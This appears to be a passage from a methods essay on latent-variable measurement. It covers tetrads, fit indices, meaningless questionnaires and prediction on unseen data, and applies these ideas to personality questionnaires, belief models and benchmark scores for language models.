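Everything so far assumes that some variable lies behind the answers. Other arrangements can produce the same correlations without a single common cause.

The tetrad representation theorem, whose proof Shafer, Kogan and Spirtes simplify and extend, seems at first to rule them out. It gives a necessary and sufficient condition on a causal diagram for tetrads to vanish in a linear model whatever the strengths of the causal paths. Roughly, the paths connecting the items have to pass through a shared variable, called a choke point. Without a choke point, the tetrads can still vanish if the path strengths happen to balance, but a defender of the common cause could call this an unlikely coincidence.

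The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson had described a case in which it would not be a coincidence. From 1916 he argued against Spearman that a test of ability draws on many small elements of the mind, which he called bonds. He left open whether a bond was an inherited trait, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought.

The same idea applies to the life satisfaction questionnaire. Suppose 1,000 small, independent influences affect how people see their lives, such as a friendly neighbour, a short commute or an old quarrel. Item 1 depends on a random 81% of them, item 2 on 64%, item 3 on 49% and item 4 on 36%, and each answer is the sum of its influences. Items 1 and 2 then depend on 810 and 640 influences and share about 518. Their correlation is 518 / √(810 × 640), or 0.72.

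In general, the expected correlation between items i and j is √(p_i p_j), where p_i is the fraction of influences that item i draws on. The square roots of the four fractions are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, so the psychologist should find nearly the same six correlations as before, and the tetrads should be close to zero. With 1,000 influences, chance would typically shift a correlation by only 0.01 or 0.02. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* notes that such models can come arbitrarily close to a factor model's correlations, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

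Thomson concluded that Spearman's general factor was mathematical, not psychological. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of Gs*, strongly disagrees. He points out that chance alone doesn't produce the pattern, because Thomson has to assume that every bond can contribute to every test and that each test draws on a particular fraction of the bonds. In his view, these fractions are factor loadings under another name, and the bonds are general intelligence "sliced and diced into pieces".

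The mathematics partly supports him. If we add up all 1,000 influences for each person, the total correlates with item 1 at 0.9, with item 2 at 0.8, and so on. When the total is held fixed, the items are on average uncorrelated. The total therefore behaves just like η.

But this doesn't make the total a common cause. It depends on the influences, much as socio-economic status depends on income and education, and it has no effect on the answers beyond theirs. Changing the total requires changing some of the influences, and each influence affects only the items that depend on it. Tredoux shows that the bonds can be redescribed as a general factor, but not that a general factor produces the scores.

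### Indicators that influence one another

Correlations can also arise because the indicators affect each other. In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed such a model of intelligence, called mutualism. Mental abilities start out unrelated in their model, but each one helps the others grow. For example, a child with a good memory learns more words, and a larger vocabulary makes new material easier to remember. The abilities become positively correlated, so factor analysis produces a general factor even though the model contains no general ability.

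Network models of mental disorders rest on similar reasoning. Poor sleep can make people tired, and tiredness can make it hard to concentrate. These symptoms would then go together because one leads to the next, and "depression" would be a name for the group.

Suppose that each of the four judgements in the questionnaire has its own independent source, all equally variable, and also rises by 0.2 points for every point on any of the other three. For example, being content with the past makes someone more inclined to think that life is going well now, and vice versa. Once the judgements have settled, every pair correlates at 2/3. The three products in the tetrad test are all 4/9, and a one-factor model with loadings of 0.82 fits perfectly.

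The perfect fit depends on the influences being equally strong. Uneven influences would usually leave some tetrads that don't vanish, which the psychologist could detect in a large enough sample. But even when the tetrads do vanish, she can't tell whether satisfaction produces the four judgements or the judgements sustain one another. She could test this by changing just one judgement, for example by persuading people to think better of their past. Their other three judgements would also rise if the judgements sustain one another, but would stay the same if satisfaction is the common cause.

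## How much does a good fit to existing data prove?

A one-factor model can fit perfectly even when the four judgements merely sustain one another, so a good fit doesn't establish what produced the answers. It can still be evidence for the model, because many sets of correlations would not have fitted. That evidence is stronger when the model could more easily have failed to fit.

### Comparing two tables

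The psychologist starts from an observed table, S, which holds the variance of each item and the covariance of each pair, ten numbers in all. (For standardised items, a covariance is the same as a correlation.) The one-factor model implies a table of its own:

Σ = λλ′ + Θ

Here λ is the column of four loadings, λλ′ is the table of their products, and Θ (theta) adds the four error variances to the diagonal. The psychologist therefore estimates eight parameters from ten numbers. This leaves the model two degrees of freedom, meaning that the data could fail to fit it in two independent ways. The tetrad conditions express the same two constraints, because two equations are enough to make three products equal.

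Software then searches for the parameter values that bring Σ (sigma) as close as possible to S. The usual measure of distance for four items is

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − 4

where |S| is the determinant of the table and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. F is zero when the two tables are identical.

Suppose again that items 3 and 4 correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42. With the best-fitting loadings, the model implies a correlation of only 0.49 between them, and it misses the other five correlations by 0.02 to 0.04. F is 0.077.

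For the chi-square test, the psychologist multiplies F by the number of people minus one. If the model is exactly right and the sample is reasonably large, the result should average about 2, the number of degrees of freedom, and exceed 6 in only 5% of samples. With 300 people the result is 23. A correct model would give a result at least that large in about one in 100,000 samples, so she rejects the model. With 50 people, the same correlations give 3.8, and she does not reject it.

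Large samples cause the opposite problem. If items 3 and 4 correlated at 0.45, the result would be below 1 with 300 people but around 20 with 10,000. The model would fail in the larger sample because of a difference of 0.03 that few psychologists would care about.

### Indices and cutoffs

Because chi-square depends so heavily on sample size, most researchers also report indices that adjust for it. The root mean square error of approximation, or RMSEA, spreads the misfit over the degrees of freedom (df) and the number of people (N):

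RMSEA = √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

A value of 0 is best. For the 300 people, it is the square root of 21 / (2 × 299), or 0.19.

The comparative fit index, or CFI, measures how much better the model does than a baseline model in which all the items are uncorrelated:

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

The baseline model has a chi-square of 538 with 6 degrees of freedom, so the CFI is 1 − 21/532, or 0.96, where 1 is the best value.

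In 1999, Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler suggested that a good model should have an RMSEA of about 0.06 or less and a CFI of about 0.95 or more, and many researchers now use these figures as cutoffs. The psychologist's model meets the CFI cutoff but misses the RMSEA cutoff by a wide margin. Its CFI is high because her items correlate strongly, so the baseline model fits very poorly and almost any common-factor model fits well by comparison. Its RMSEA is high partly because the misfit is divided by only two degrees of freedom.

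In *To Check or Not to Check?*, Robitzsch (2023) doubts that fit cutoffs carry over between models that differ in complexity. He suggests that dynamic cutoffs, calculated separately for each model, might help.

Hayduk (2016), in *Improving measurement-invariance assessments*, objects to the more basic habit of excusing a failed chi-square test with a favourable fit index. One of his examples is a model that Cheung and Lau fitted to answers from Britain and the United States to twelve survey questions about work. The model's three latent variables were the job's context, its content and the work environment. Its chi-square was 399.6 with 102 degrees of freedom, about 20 standard deviations above the average for an exactly correct model. Cheung and Lau still accepted the fit as adequate.

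Hayduk then tested the model again by adding each person's sex and age. If the three latent variables produced the answers, sex and age should be related to the answers only through those variables. In each country, the model had to account for 24 new covariances with six effects. Its values were clearly wrong for ten of the 24 in Britain and 13 in the United States.

Hayduk is right that a good fit index doesn't cancel the evidence against a model. But chi-square alone can't distinguish a trivial gap between model and data in a huge sample from a serious gap in a modest one, so researchers also need to look at the individual gaps. The psychologist would find one large gap, for the pair of items 3 and 4. She could not have located it from an RMSEA of 0.19 or a CFI of 0.96.

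### Could the model have failed?

Passing all of these checks may still be weak evidence for a model. In *How persuasive is a good fit?* (2000), Roberts and Pashler argue that a reader told only that a theory fits the data does not know what range of outcomes the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out those outcomes, or how likely those outcomes were in the first place.

The psychologist can see why the theory's flexibility matters by dropping item 4, since she can then solve for the three remaining loadings exactly. For item 1, the solution is

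λ_1 = √(r12 × r13 / r23)

which gives √(0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56), or 0.9. Almost any three positive correlations would have produced a perfect fit (the exceptions are those that give a loading above 1). She could have promised a perfect fit before handing out the questionnaire.

In her sample of 50, the one-factor model passed the chi-square test even though items 3 and 4 correlated at 0.60. A useful test of fit needs more precise data, because passing in a sample that small does little to exclude an extra link between the two items.

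The likelihood of other outcomes depends on the items. If the psychologist had written four near-paraphrases of "I am satisfied with my life", almost anyone would have expected all six correlations to be about the same, whatever "satisfied" meant to the people who answered. Correlations that similar are enough for the one-factor model to fit.

Roberts and Pashler also say they knew of no theory that was supported mainly by good fits and later led to demonstrable progress. Rodgers and Rowe offered six counterexamples, three from psychology and three from outside it, including Kepler's work. In their *Reply to Rodgers and Rowe (2002)*, Roberts and Pashler answer that the three from outside psychology are cases of good practice, because it was clear which observations would have contradicted the theory. They consider the three from psychology flawed. This reply makes their historical claim harder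 to refute, since any success can count as good practice if the theory ruled out enough, but their logical argument doesn't depend on that claim.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to a model's flexibility, because two models with the same number can differ in how many patterns of data they fit. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues warn that when a model tends to fit many possible patterns, its good fit to the actual data is more likely to be a "red herring" than a sign of insight.

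### Different latent variables, identical covariances

Fit can't distinguish some models from each other, however large the sample. The simplest case occurs when a model has two latent variables.

Suppose the psychologist writes two questions about work and two about family. Questions on the same topic correlate at 0.58, and questions on different topics correlate at 0.40. She can explain these correlations either with overall satisfaction plus a tendency to be happier with work than with family, or with work satisfaction and family satisfaction. In both explanations, the two latent variables are uncorrelated.

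| Questions | Loading on overall satisfaction | Loading on work over family | Loading on work satisfaction | Loading on family satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About work | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| About family | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

The products of the loadings add up to the same correlations in both versions. For two questions about work, the first pair of columns gives 0.49 + 0.09 and the second gives 0.50 + 0.08, which both equal 0.58. For one question about work and one about family, the sums are 0.49 − 0.09 and 0.20 + 0.20, which both equal 0.40.

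Statisticians call the step from one version to the other a rotation. If η_1 is overall satisfaction and η_2 is the preference for work, the new latent variables are (η_1 + η_2)/√2 and (η_1 − η_2)/√2. In general, a rotation multiplies the table of loadings, Λ, by a matrix T for which TT′ is the identity matrix, so that

(ΛT)(ΛT)′ = ΛTT′Λ′ = ΛΛ′

The implied covariances don't change, and neither do chi-square, RMSEA or CFI. T can represent a rotation through any angle, so infinitely many versions of the model fit equally well. If the psychologist allows the latent variables to correlate, at 0.69, she can also have each question load on only work satisfaction or only family satisfaction, with a loading of 0.76. This version is easier to read, and researchers often choose a rotation for that reason, but it fits the data no better than the others.

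A model with one latent variable avoids this problem, because the only possible rotation reverses the sign, so that the variable measures dissatisfaction instead of satisfaction. But a good fit still doesn't prove that the model is correct. Hayduk notes that a single factor can sometimes perfectly fit data from three latent variables.

Revelle calls factors "convenient fictions" in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models* (2023), one way among several to organise a table of covariances. He accuses psychologists of valuing internal consistency (how strongly the items of a scale correlate with one another) and neat models above useful measures. He also has evidence that the one-factor equation misleads people about error. Nine items on impulsivity correlated with one another at only 0.11 on average, which suggests that each answer is mostly noise. But when people answered the same items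 several weeks later, their answers to each item correlated with their earlier ones at 0.52 on average. Much of what the model treats as error (ε) was therefore a stable part of how people answered that item.

That is a good reason not to treat everything outside the common factor as noise. But Revelle's preference for usefulness is less help to someone who wants to know what a score measures. Jane Loevinger had compared studying prediction alone to learning rules for boiling an egg without any chemistry. Revelle replies that boiling an egg is sometimes more important than years of chemistry. That may be true, but the rules don't explain how boiling changes the egg.

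### Questionnaires about nothing

In 2017, the measurement researcher Andrew Maul tested whether the usual statistics would detect a meaningless questionnaire. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* (Arias et al., 2020) summarises his three studies. In the first, with 400 participants, he took a scale of beliefs about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with "gavagai", a word the philosopher W. V. Quine had invented for a thought experiment about translation. One item read "You can always substantially change how gavagai you are". In the second study, the items were the scrambled Latin that designers use as placeholder text. The third had no statements, only item numbers and a scale for the answers.

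Maul judged the results partly by Cronbach's alpha, the most common estimate of reliability. For k standardised items with an average correlation of r̄, it is

α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

The life satisfaction items have an average correlation of 0.56, so their alpha is about 0.83. Many researchers regard 0.7 or 0.8 as acceptable.

| Study | Items | Alpha | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Gavagai" in place of "intelligence" | 0.91 | Two correlated factors account for 99% of the common variance |
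| 2 | Scrambled Latin | 0.96 | One factor accounts for 92% |
| 3 | Numbers only | 0.96 | One factor accounts for 98% |

The gavagai scores also correlated at 0.41 with the original intelligence scale and at 0.09 with both agreeableness and openness. Maul concluded that researchers should expect such favourable results from survey data by default, and should not treat them as evidence that a questionnaire measures a psychological attribute.

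Rhemtulla, Borsboom and van Bork (2017), in *How to Measure Nothing*, replied that this goes too far. Researchers usually have to rewrite and discard items before a scale gives good results. Maul's items gave good results because they were interchangeable, and in the third study identical. The psychologist Raymond Cattell had called the result of asking the same question repeatedly a "bloated specific". Rhemtulla and colleagues also doubt that the gavagai scale measured nothing. Each person may have replaced the word with a trait of their choosing and answered consistently about that trait. They would have been more worried if items drawn at random from different scales had given equally good results.

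They agree with Maul, however, that self-reports are hard to validate, and they explain why the usual methods didn't expose the problem. Most of those methods assume that the items measure the intended attribute and aren't designed to show otherwise.

Two other replies accept much of Maul's case. Torres Irribarra (2017), in *Measuring Well What Is Ill Defined*, complains that Maul concentrates on whether attributes exist and can be measured and ignores what a survey is for. *Likert or Not, Survey (In)validation Requires Explicit Theories and True Grit* (2017) raises some objections to Maul's demonstration but strongly endorses his message.

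Arias et al. tested the explanation that people had supplied their own meanings. They gave the gavagai scale to 610 people and then asked whether the word had meant anything to them. Most (81%) said it had, and some of them took it to mean intelligence and others personality. Among those who read it as intelligence, alpha was 0.97 and the scores correlated at 0.94 with the real intelligence scale. Among the 19% who gave the word no meaning, alpha was 0.55 and the correlation was 0.21. So the scale did measure something for most people, but not the same thing for everyone.

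This explanation works less well for pure gibberish. In their second study, Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. The same people also rated themselves on seven real adjectives for extraversion, such as "talkative" and "bold", and on seven statements that had little to do with one another.

| Items | Alpha | RMSEA of one-factor model | CFI of one-factor model |
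|---|---|---|---|
| Invented adjectives | 0.89 | 0.019 | 0.99 |
| Extraversion adjectives | 0.91 | 0.145 | 0.85 |

By the usual cutoffs, the invented adjectives fit one factor almost perfectly and the real ones don't. This makes sense because invented words have no meanings to share, whereas "extraverted" and "talkative" share a meaning that "bold" doesn't. That gives the pair an extra link like the one between items 3 and 4. The unrelated statements showed no factor at all, which supports Rhemtulla and colleagues' claim that consistency isn't automatic when people can see that the items differ.

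The answers to the invented adjectives seem to have come from three kinds of respondent: people who kept to the middle of the scale, people who kept disagreeing, and people who answered more or less at random. These groups have no natural order, so they don't form a continuum. Every pair of items still correlates to a similar degree, because someone who disagrees with one item will disagree with the next. Arias et al. confirmed with simulated data that a one-factor model could perfectly fit answers from a mixture of four such groups, with an alpha of 0.87.

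One result from the first study may help detect this problem. Half of the gavagai items stated that people can change their gavagai level, and half that they can't. Among people who gave the word a meaning, those who agreed with one kind of item tended to disagree with the other. Among people who gave it no meaning, those who agreed that you can change your gavagai level also tended to agree that you can't.

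### The personalities of 56 language models

Researchers now give personality questionnaires to language models and report that one model is more agreeable or less neurotic than another. In June 2026, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, used reversed items to check whether such differences come from traits. A forward-keyed item for neuroticism is "I worry about things", and a reverse-keyed one is "I keep my cool". Their equation for respondent i's answer to item j is

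x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here m is the midpoint of the answer scale, θ (theta) is the respondent's trait, and k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. The term b is a response bias, a tendency towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about, and ε is noise. The table shows how four respondents would answer on a scale from 1 to 5 without noise.

| Respondent | Trait θ | Bias b | "I worry about things" | "I keep my cool" |
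|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious, no bias | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm, no bias | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Average, tends to agree | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| Average, tends to disagree | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

If a researcher had used only "I worry about things", the anxious respondent and the one who tends to agree would look the same. The reversed item separates them, because differences in anxiety move the two answers in opposite directions, while differences in the tendency to agree move them in the same direction.

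The algebra makes this exact. A respondent's average is θ + b over the forward items and 2m − θ + b over the reversed ones, apart from noise. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of these two averages across respondents is

Cov = Var(b) − Var(θ)

A positive correlation between forward and reversed averages therefore means respondents differ more in bias than in the trait, and a negative one means they differ more in the trait. With enough items for the noise to average out, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences, where ρ (rho) is that correlation.

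Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item questionnaire on the five main personality traits to 56 models trained to follow instructions. Forty-six had published weights and between 1 and 70 billion parameters. The other ten were proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each model answered every item in a fresh conversation. For comparison, Meyer and colleagues used 20,993 people's answers to the same questionnaire.

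For neuroticism, average scores on the forward and reversed items correlated at −0.82 among people and +0.68 among models, so bias accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of the differences between models. Across all five traits, the ranges were 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave the same answer to every item, but leaving them out did not change the sign of any correlation.

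The bias ran in both directions, so it wasn't simply a habit of saying yes. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, and on agreeableness and conscientiousness their typical bias was no greater than a typical person's.

The shares describe differences between respondents, not how any one model produces an answer. If developers had trained all 56 models to be equally agreeable, bias would account for nearly all the differences in measured agreeableness, even if the bias were small. The models did cluster near the midpoint of each trait, but their biases were also large in absolute terms. Averaged over the personality and risk measures that had reversed items, the bias was 0.48 for open models and 0.23 for proprietary ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person.

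Meyer and colleagues then measured internal consistency across 29 instruments, adding 24 questionnaires and choice tasks about risk. A choice task has the equivalent of reversed items when the risky option is "A" in some problems and "B" in others. On instruments with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On instruments with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, alpha fell to about zero or below, reaching −0.52 on one task. (Alpha is negative when the items correlate negatively on average.) Across the instruments, the correlation between the proportion of reversed items and the average correlation among items was −0.95 for models and −0.41 for people. For models, this correlation was −0.83 or stronger in all ten ways of presenting the questions.

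For these models, a high alpha on a one-sided questionnaire was therefore almost no evidence of a trait. The models may still have stable dispositions. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether the fault lies in the models or in items such as "I like to go to parties", which assume a human life. They tested only personality and attitudes to risk, with each model in its default state.

The life satisfaction questionnaire is one-sided too, since agreeing with any of its four items counts as being satisfied. Its alpha of 0.83 could come partly from a habit of agreeing, and the psychologist could check by adding reversed items such as "My life is going badly". If people who agreed more with the original four also agreed more with these, the habit would be the cause. Reversed items would not reveal the effect of mood, though, because a bad mood, like real dissatisfaction, would make people agree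 more with the new items and less with the old ones.

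## What does predicting unseen data add?

A model can fit a set of answers partly because the psychologist chose its loadings to match them. She can remove that advantage by fixing the loadings and then predicting answers she didn't use to estimate them. How much she learns from a successful prediction depends on which data she withheld.

### Overfitting

Suppose she asks 50 people for ten irrelevant numbers, such as their house number and the last digit of their phone number, and uses regression to predict their answers to item 1 from those numbers. The regression will still account for about 20% of the variance in item 1 on average (10/49), because each extra weight lets it fit chance patterns in those 50 people's data. This is overfitting, so the same weights would typically predict new people's answers less accurately than guessing the average for everyone.

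Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out the usual remedy, the holdout method. Researchers estimate a model on one set of cases and calculate its average error on another:

R̂ = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

Here f(x_i) is the prediction for person i, y_i is that person's actual answer, and ℓ is the penalty for a mistake, such as the squared difference. This average estimates the error to expect among further people from the same population if three conditions hold:

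- the model is independent of the held-out data;
- the held-out cases are independent draws from one population;
- there are enough of them.

The psychologist would break the first condition if she looked at the results for the second group, revised her model and tested it on that group again.

Even when all three conditions are met, the test can't detect a problem that both groups share, because the second group answers the same questions in the same setting.

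### What to withhold

She can ask more of the model by withholding more than people. The table gives an example of each kind of test.

| Withheld | Example | What a success counts against | What could still explain a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Predict answers in a new group with the old loadings | Loadings that match chance features of the first group | Mood drives the answers in both groups |
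| An item | Predict how a new item correlates with the old ones | A pattern peculiar to the items she started with | Mood affects the new item too |
| A kind of item | Predict reversed items from the original ones | A habit of agreeing | Mood affects both kinds |
| A domain | Predict answers in another country | Customs or wording peculiar to the first country | Mood works the same way in both countries |
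| An outside criterion | Predict who will leave their job within a year | Answers that are related to nothing beyond the questionnaire | Poor health lowers the scores and also makes people leave |

Withholding an item can mean two things. In the easier version, the psychologist already knows item 4's loading from the first group and predicts new people's answers. In the harder version, item 4 is new, so she needs one correlation to find its loading. If item 4 correlates with item 1 at 0.54, its loading must be 0.54 / 0.9, or 0.6. She can then predict that it correlates with items 2 and 3 at 0.48 and 0.42, and either prediction could be wrong.

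Failure to predict an outside criterion is harder to interpret. In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict events in young people's lives, and every model did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable. Freiesleben and Zezulka reply that this conclusion requires ruling out other explanations, such as a small sample or unmeasured predictors. Similarly, people leave jobs for many reasons, so a weak correlation between questionnaire scores and leaving wouldn't show that the scores measure the wrong property.

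### Predicting item 4

To predict item 4 for new people, the psychologist first estimates η from their answers to items 1 to 3. The best weight for each answer is proportional to its loading divided by its error variance, which gives

η̂ = 0.59 x_1 + 0.28 x_2 + 0.17 x_3

She then multiplies this estimate by item 4's loading, 0.6. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on items 1 and 2, and exactly average on item 3, has an estimated η of 0.87 and a predicted score of 0.52 on item 4.

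The estimate accounts for 87.5% of the variance in η, and η accounts for 36% of the variance in item 4. Her predictions therefore account for about 31.5% of the variance in item 4 (0.875 × 0.36). This is close to the maximum, because even if she knew each person's η exactly, the 64% of the variance that is item 4's own error would remain unexplained.

All these figures would be the same if η were mood, so the psychologist could test any number of new people without learning which property she had measured.

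She would learn more by withholding answers from a later occasion. Suppose that η is the earlier blend of 0.6 times life satisfaction and 0.8 times mood, that satisfaction doesn't change over a month, and that moods a month apart are unrelated. Today's answers to items 1 to 3 could then account for only about 4% of the variance in next month's answers to item 4. If η were satisfaction alone, the figure would still be 31.5%.

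Explained variance is less natural for items that people can only agree or disagree with. Domingue, Rahal and colleagues (2025), in *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, offer an alternative that compares predictions to bets on a weighted coin. Suppose 60% of people agree with an item. Without further information, predicting someone's answer is like predicting a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Now suppose a model correctly separates people into two equal groups, one in which 80% agree and one in which 40% do. Predicting their answers is now about as hard as predicting a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. The index is the relative gain:

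IMV = (w_1 − w_0) / w_0

With w_0 = 0.60 and w_1 = 0.73, the index is about 0.21. Zhang, Rahal and colleagues apply it to factor models and held-out data in *Evaluating Model Predictive Performance in Confirmatory Factor Analysis with Binary Outcomes*. In their simulations, the index detected misspecified models and, unlike chi-square, was insensitive to sample size. It can also show which items a model predicts badly.

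### Does it matter which came first?

Philosophers call it accommodation when someone builds a theory to fit known facts, and prediction when the theory comes first. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that successful predictions give a theory special support. John Stuart Mill disagreed because he thought the same facts should support a theory equally, whichever came first.

The new item seems to support Mill's view. Its correlations of 0.48 and 0.42 satisfy the tetrad conditions, and the model rules out the same patterns, whether the psychologist collected the data for item 4 last year or collects them tomorrow.

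But suppose she had looked through 20 unrelated questions for one that correlated with life satisfaction. At the usual 5% significance threshold, she would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one by luck. If she then tested that question on a new group, luck would produce a significant correlation only 5% of the time. The second result is more convincing because she couldn't have picked the question for how it performed in the new group.

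So the date matters less than whether the data could influence the choice of model. Mill is right that a complete record of everything a researcher tried would let others discount the first result properly. Readers rarely have such a record, which is a good practical reason to ask for new data. Statistical penalties for complexity are only a partial substitute. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 to a measure of misfit for each parameter in the final model, but it doesn't account for the models that the researcher tried and dropped.

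A held-out group can also lose its independence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) preregistered the fit it would accept for its questionnaire, including a CFI above 0.90 and an RMSEA below 0.08. On the half of the data reserved for confirmation, the RMSEA was 0.079 but the CFI was only 0.528. The researchers then fitted a more flexible factor model to the same half, which raised the CFI to 0.646. Because the failed test had prompted this change, even a good fit would have been accommodation.

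They instead based their claim of replicability on the loadings from the two halves, which were very similar. Their congruence was at least 0.957, where 1 means that the loadings are proportional. This is decent evidence that the loadings weren't peculiar to one half, but it doesn't show that the model is good, because a poor model can have the same flaws in both halves.

### One belief behind sixteen answers

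The most ambitious of these tests withholds several things at once. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a language model will respond to different requests about the same case. They used nine models and three domains:

- **Kidney disease:** the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey. The unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease.
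- **Werewolf:** the model reads the transcript of a game in which some players hide their role as werewolves. The unknown is whether a particular player is one.
- **Forecasting:** the model reads about two conditions of a social science experiment. The unknown is whether the average response is higher in the first.

Each domain had 500 cases, with 16 prompts per case. In three prompts, the model had to estimate how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale or by choosing among ranges. In another, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 prompts also required a decision but stated its terms, using three framings with four prompts each. In the first framing, the model was to act if the probability exceeded a given threshold. In the second, it could accept a bet, and in the third, one kind of mistake was worse than the other.

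Smolin and Wilder used equivalent terms in each framing. A bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease, p, satisfies 4p > 1 − p, or p > 20%. An instruction to screen above 20% should lead to the same choice, as should a statement that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy patient.

Their measurement model assumes that the 16 outputs factorise given the latent belief z. As with Junker's binary fraction, a single number could satisfy this whatever the outputs were, so the model needs further restrictions. For a yes-or-no decision, Smolin and Wilder use

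logit Pr(act) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The chance of acting can therefore only rise with z. Suppose β is 2 and α is 2.77. The model would then act half the time at z = 0.2, 94% of the time at z = 0.5 and 16% of the time at z = 0.1. The reported probability also has to equal z on average, which ties z to a familiar scale. The questionnaire's η has no such anchor.

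They estimated these parameters on about 64% of the cases, used another 16% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and predicted the reports. The test cases were therefore new, and z was inferred without the kind of output being predicted, although training had included examples of every kind.

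For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80–95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60–90% of the variance. The paper's introduction slightly overstates the ranking figure as above 90%. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and predictability broadly rose with general capability.

Smolin and Wilder then made the test harder by requiring a single formula for all three framings:

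logit Pr(act) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)]

Here τ (tau) is the threshold that the prompt implies, such as 20%. They estimated α and β from two framings and predicted decisions in the third. They also trained on two domains and tested on the third, then withheld a framing and a domain together. The strongest models remained highly predictable, with nearly perfect ranking and about 60–80% of the variance explained. Predictions for weaker models got worse. This is better evidence than the first test because a predictor that had only learned habits for each prompt would have had no basis for predicting decisions in a new framing.

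Smolin and Wilder also tested whether the model was too simple by extending it in two ways. One extension gave each case two latent variables instead of one. The other replaced the logit formula for the chance of acting with a monotone spline, a flexible rising curve. For all 27 combinations of model and domain, they predicted each output from the other 15. Neither extension noticeably improved the predictions.

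One number was enough for these outputs, which is less surprising than it would be for a personality test because all 16 prompts concern the same event in the same case. They are closer to paraphrases than the four life satisfaction items are. Repetition is a weaker explanation for the transfer to new framings, since the model also has to account for the different terms.

Smolin and Wilder's other results show where models' outputs and beliefs differ. For the best models, the single numerical report recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of the full set of outputs. Weaker models' reports were less informative, and their decisions often depended on the framing. For instance, they tended to need a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not on the probability scale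 assumed in the prompts.

Some of what z captures is also specific to a particular conversation, not to the model in general. In a separate experiment, two models wrote several lines of reasoning about each case and then answered repeatedly from each one. For a given case, about half of the variance in reported probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning. Beliefs inferred from one line of reasoning still helped to predict decisions made from another, but usually less well.

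The study covers only yes-or-no unknowns and one-off decisions. Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which any of the 16 responses failed to follow the required format. They kept over 95% of cases for most models and domains, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If that model was more erratic on the dropped cases, the remaining ones make it look more coherent than it is.

A language model might instead answer every prompt according to its estimate of what a typical expert would think. This rival property could produce the same 16 outputs as the model's own degree of belief, in both old and new domains. Smolin and Wilder checked whether decisions carried information about the true outcome that z left out, and found very little for capable models. Their check tests whether z is complete, but it can't tell the two properties apart.

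### Capabilities behind benchmark scores

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses prediction to choose between models of ability. His data are the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult problems that range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. He compares three ways of getting from scores to capabilities:

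- **Latent factor models** explain the scores by a few hidden factors plus error, as in the questionnaire, and leave out the size of the language model.
- **Observational scaling laws** summarise the scores by principal components, the weighted sums that account for as much of the variance as possible. They have no separate term for measurement error.
- **The structured capabilities model**, which is Kearns's own, combines hidden factors and error with an equation in which capabilities depend on the logarithm of a language model's size.

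Kearns also converts scores to a logit scale, because performance tends to follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. On the converted scores, the ordinary factor model had a CFI of 0.984 and an RMSEA of 0.062. The structured model fit slightly worse, at 0.978 and 0.068, but had a better AIC (218,743 against 222,038, where lower is better), so Kearns considers it more parsimonious.

He also argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a stand-in for size. In an ordinary factor model of the unconverted scores, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In the structured model, it accounted for 41%. However, the largest factor also accounted for 41% in an ordinary factor model of the converted scores, which used no information about size. The drop therefore seems to come from the change of scale rather than from adding size to the model.

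For the prediction test, Kearns withheld one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used them to predict scores on the withheld one. The withheld subtask was only partly unseen, because he used the lowest 80% of its scores to learn how it depended on the capabilities and tested on the highest 20%. The table shows the average squared errors on the logit scale, with a baseline that uses size alone.

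| Predictor | Error on the lowest 80% | Error on the highest 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 0.860 | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 0.907 | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 1.699 | 3.561 |

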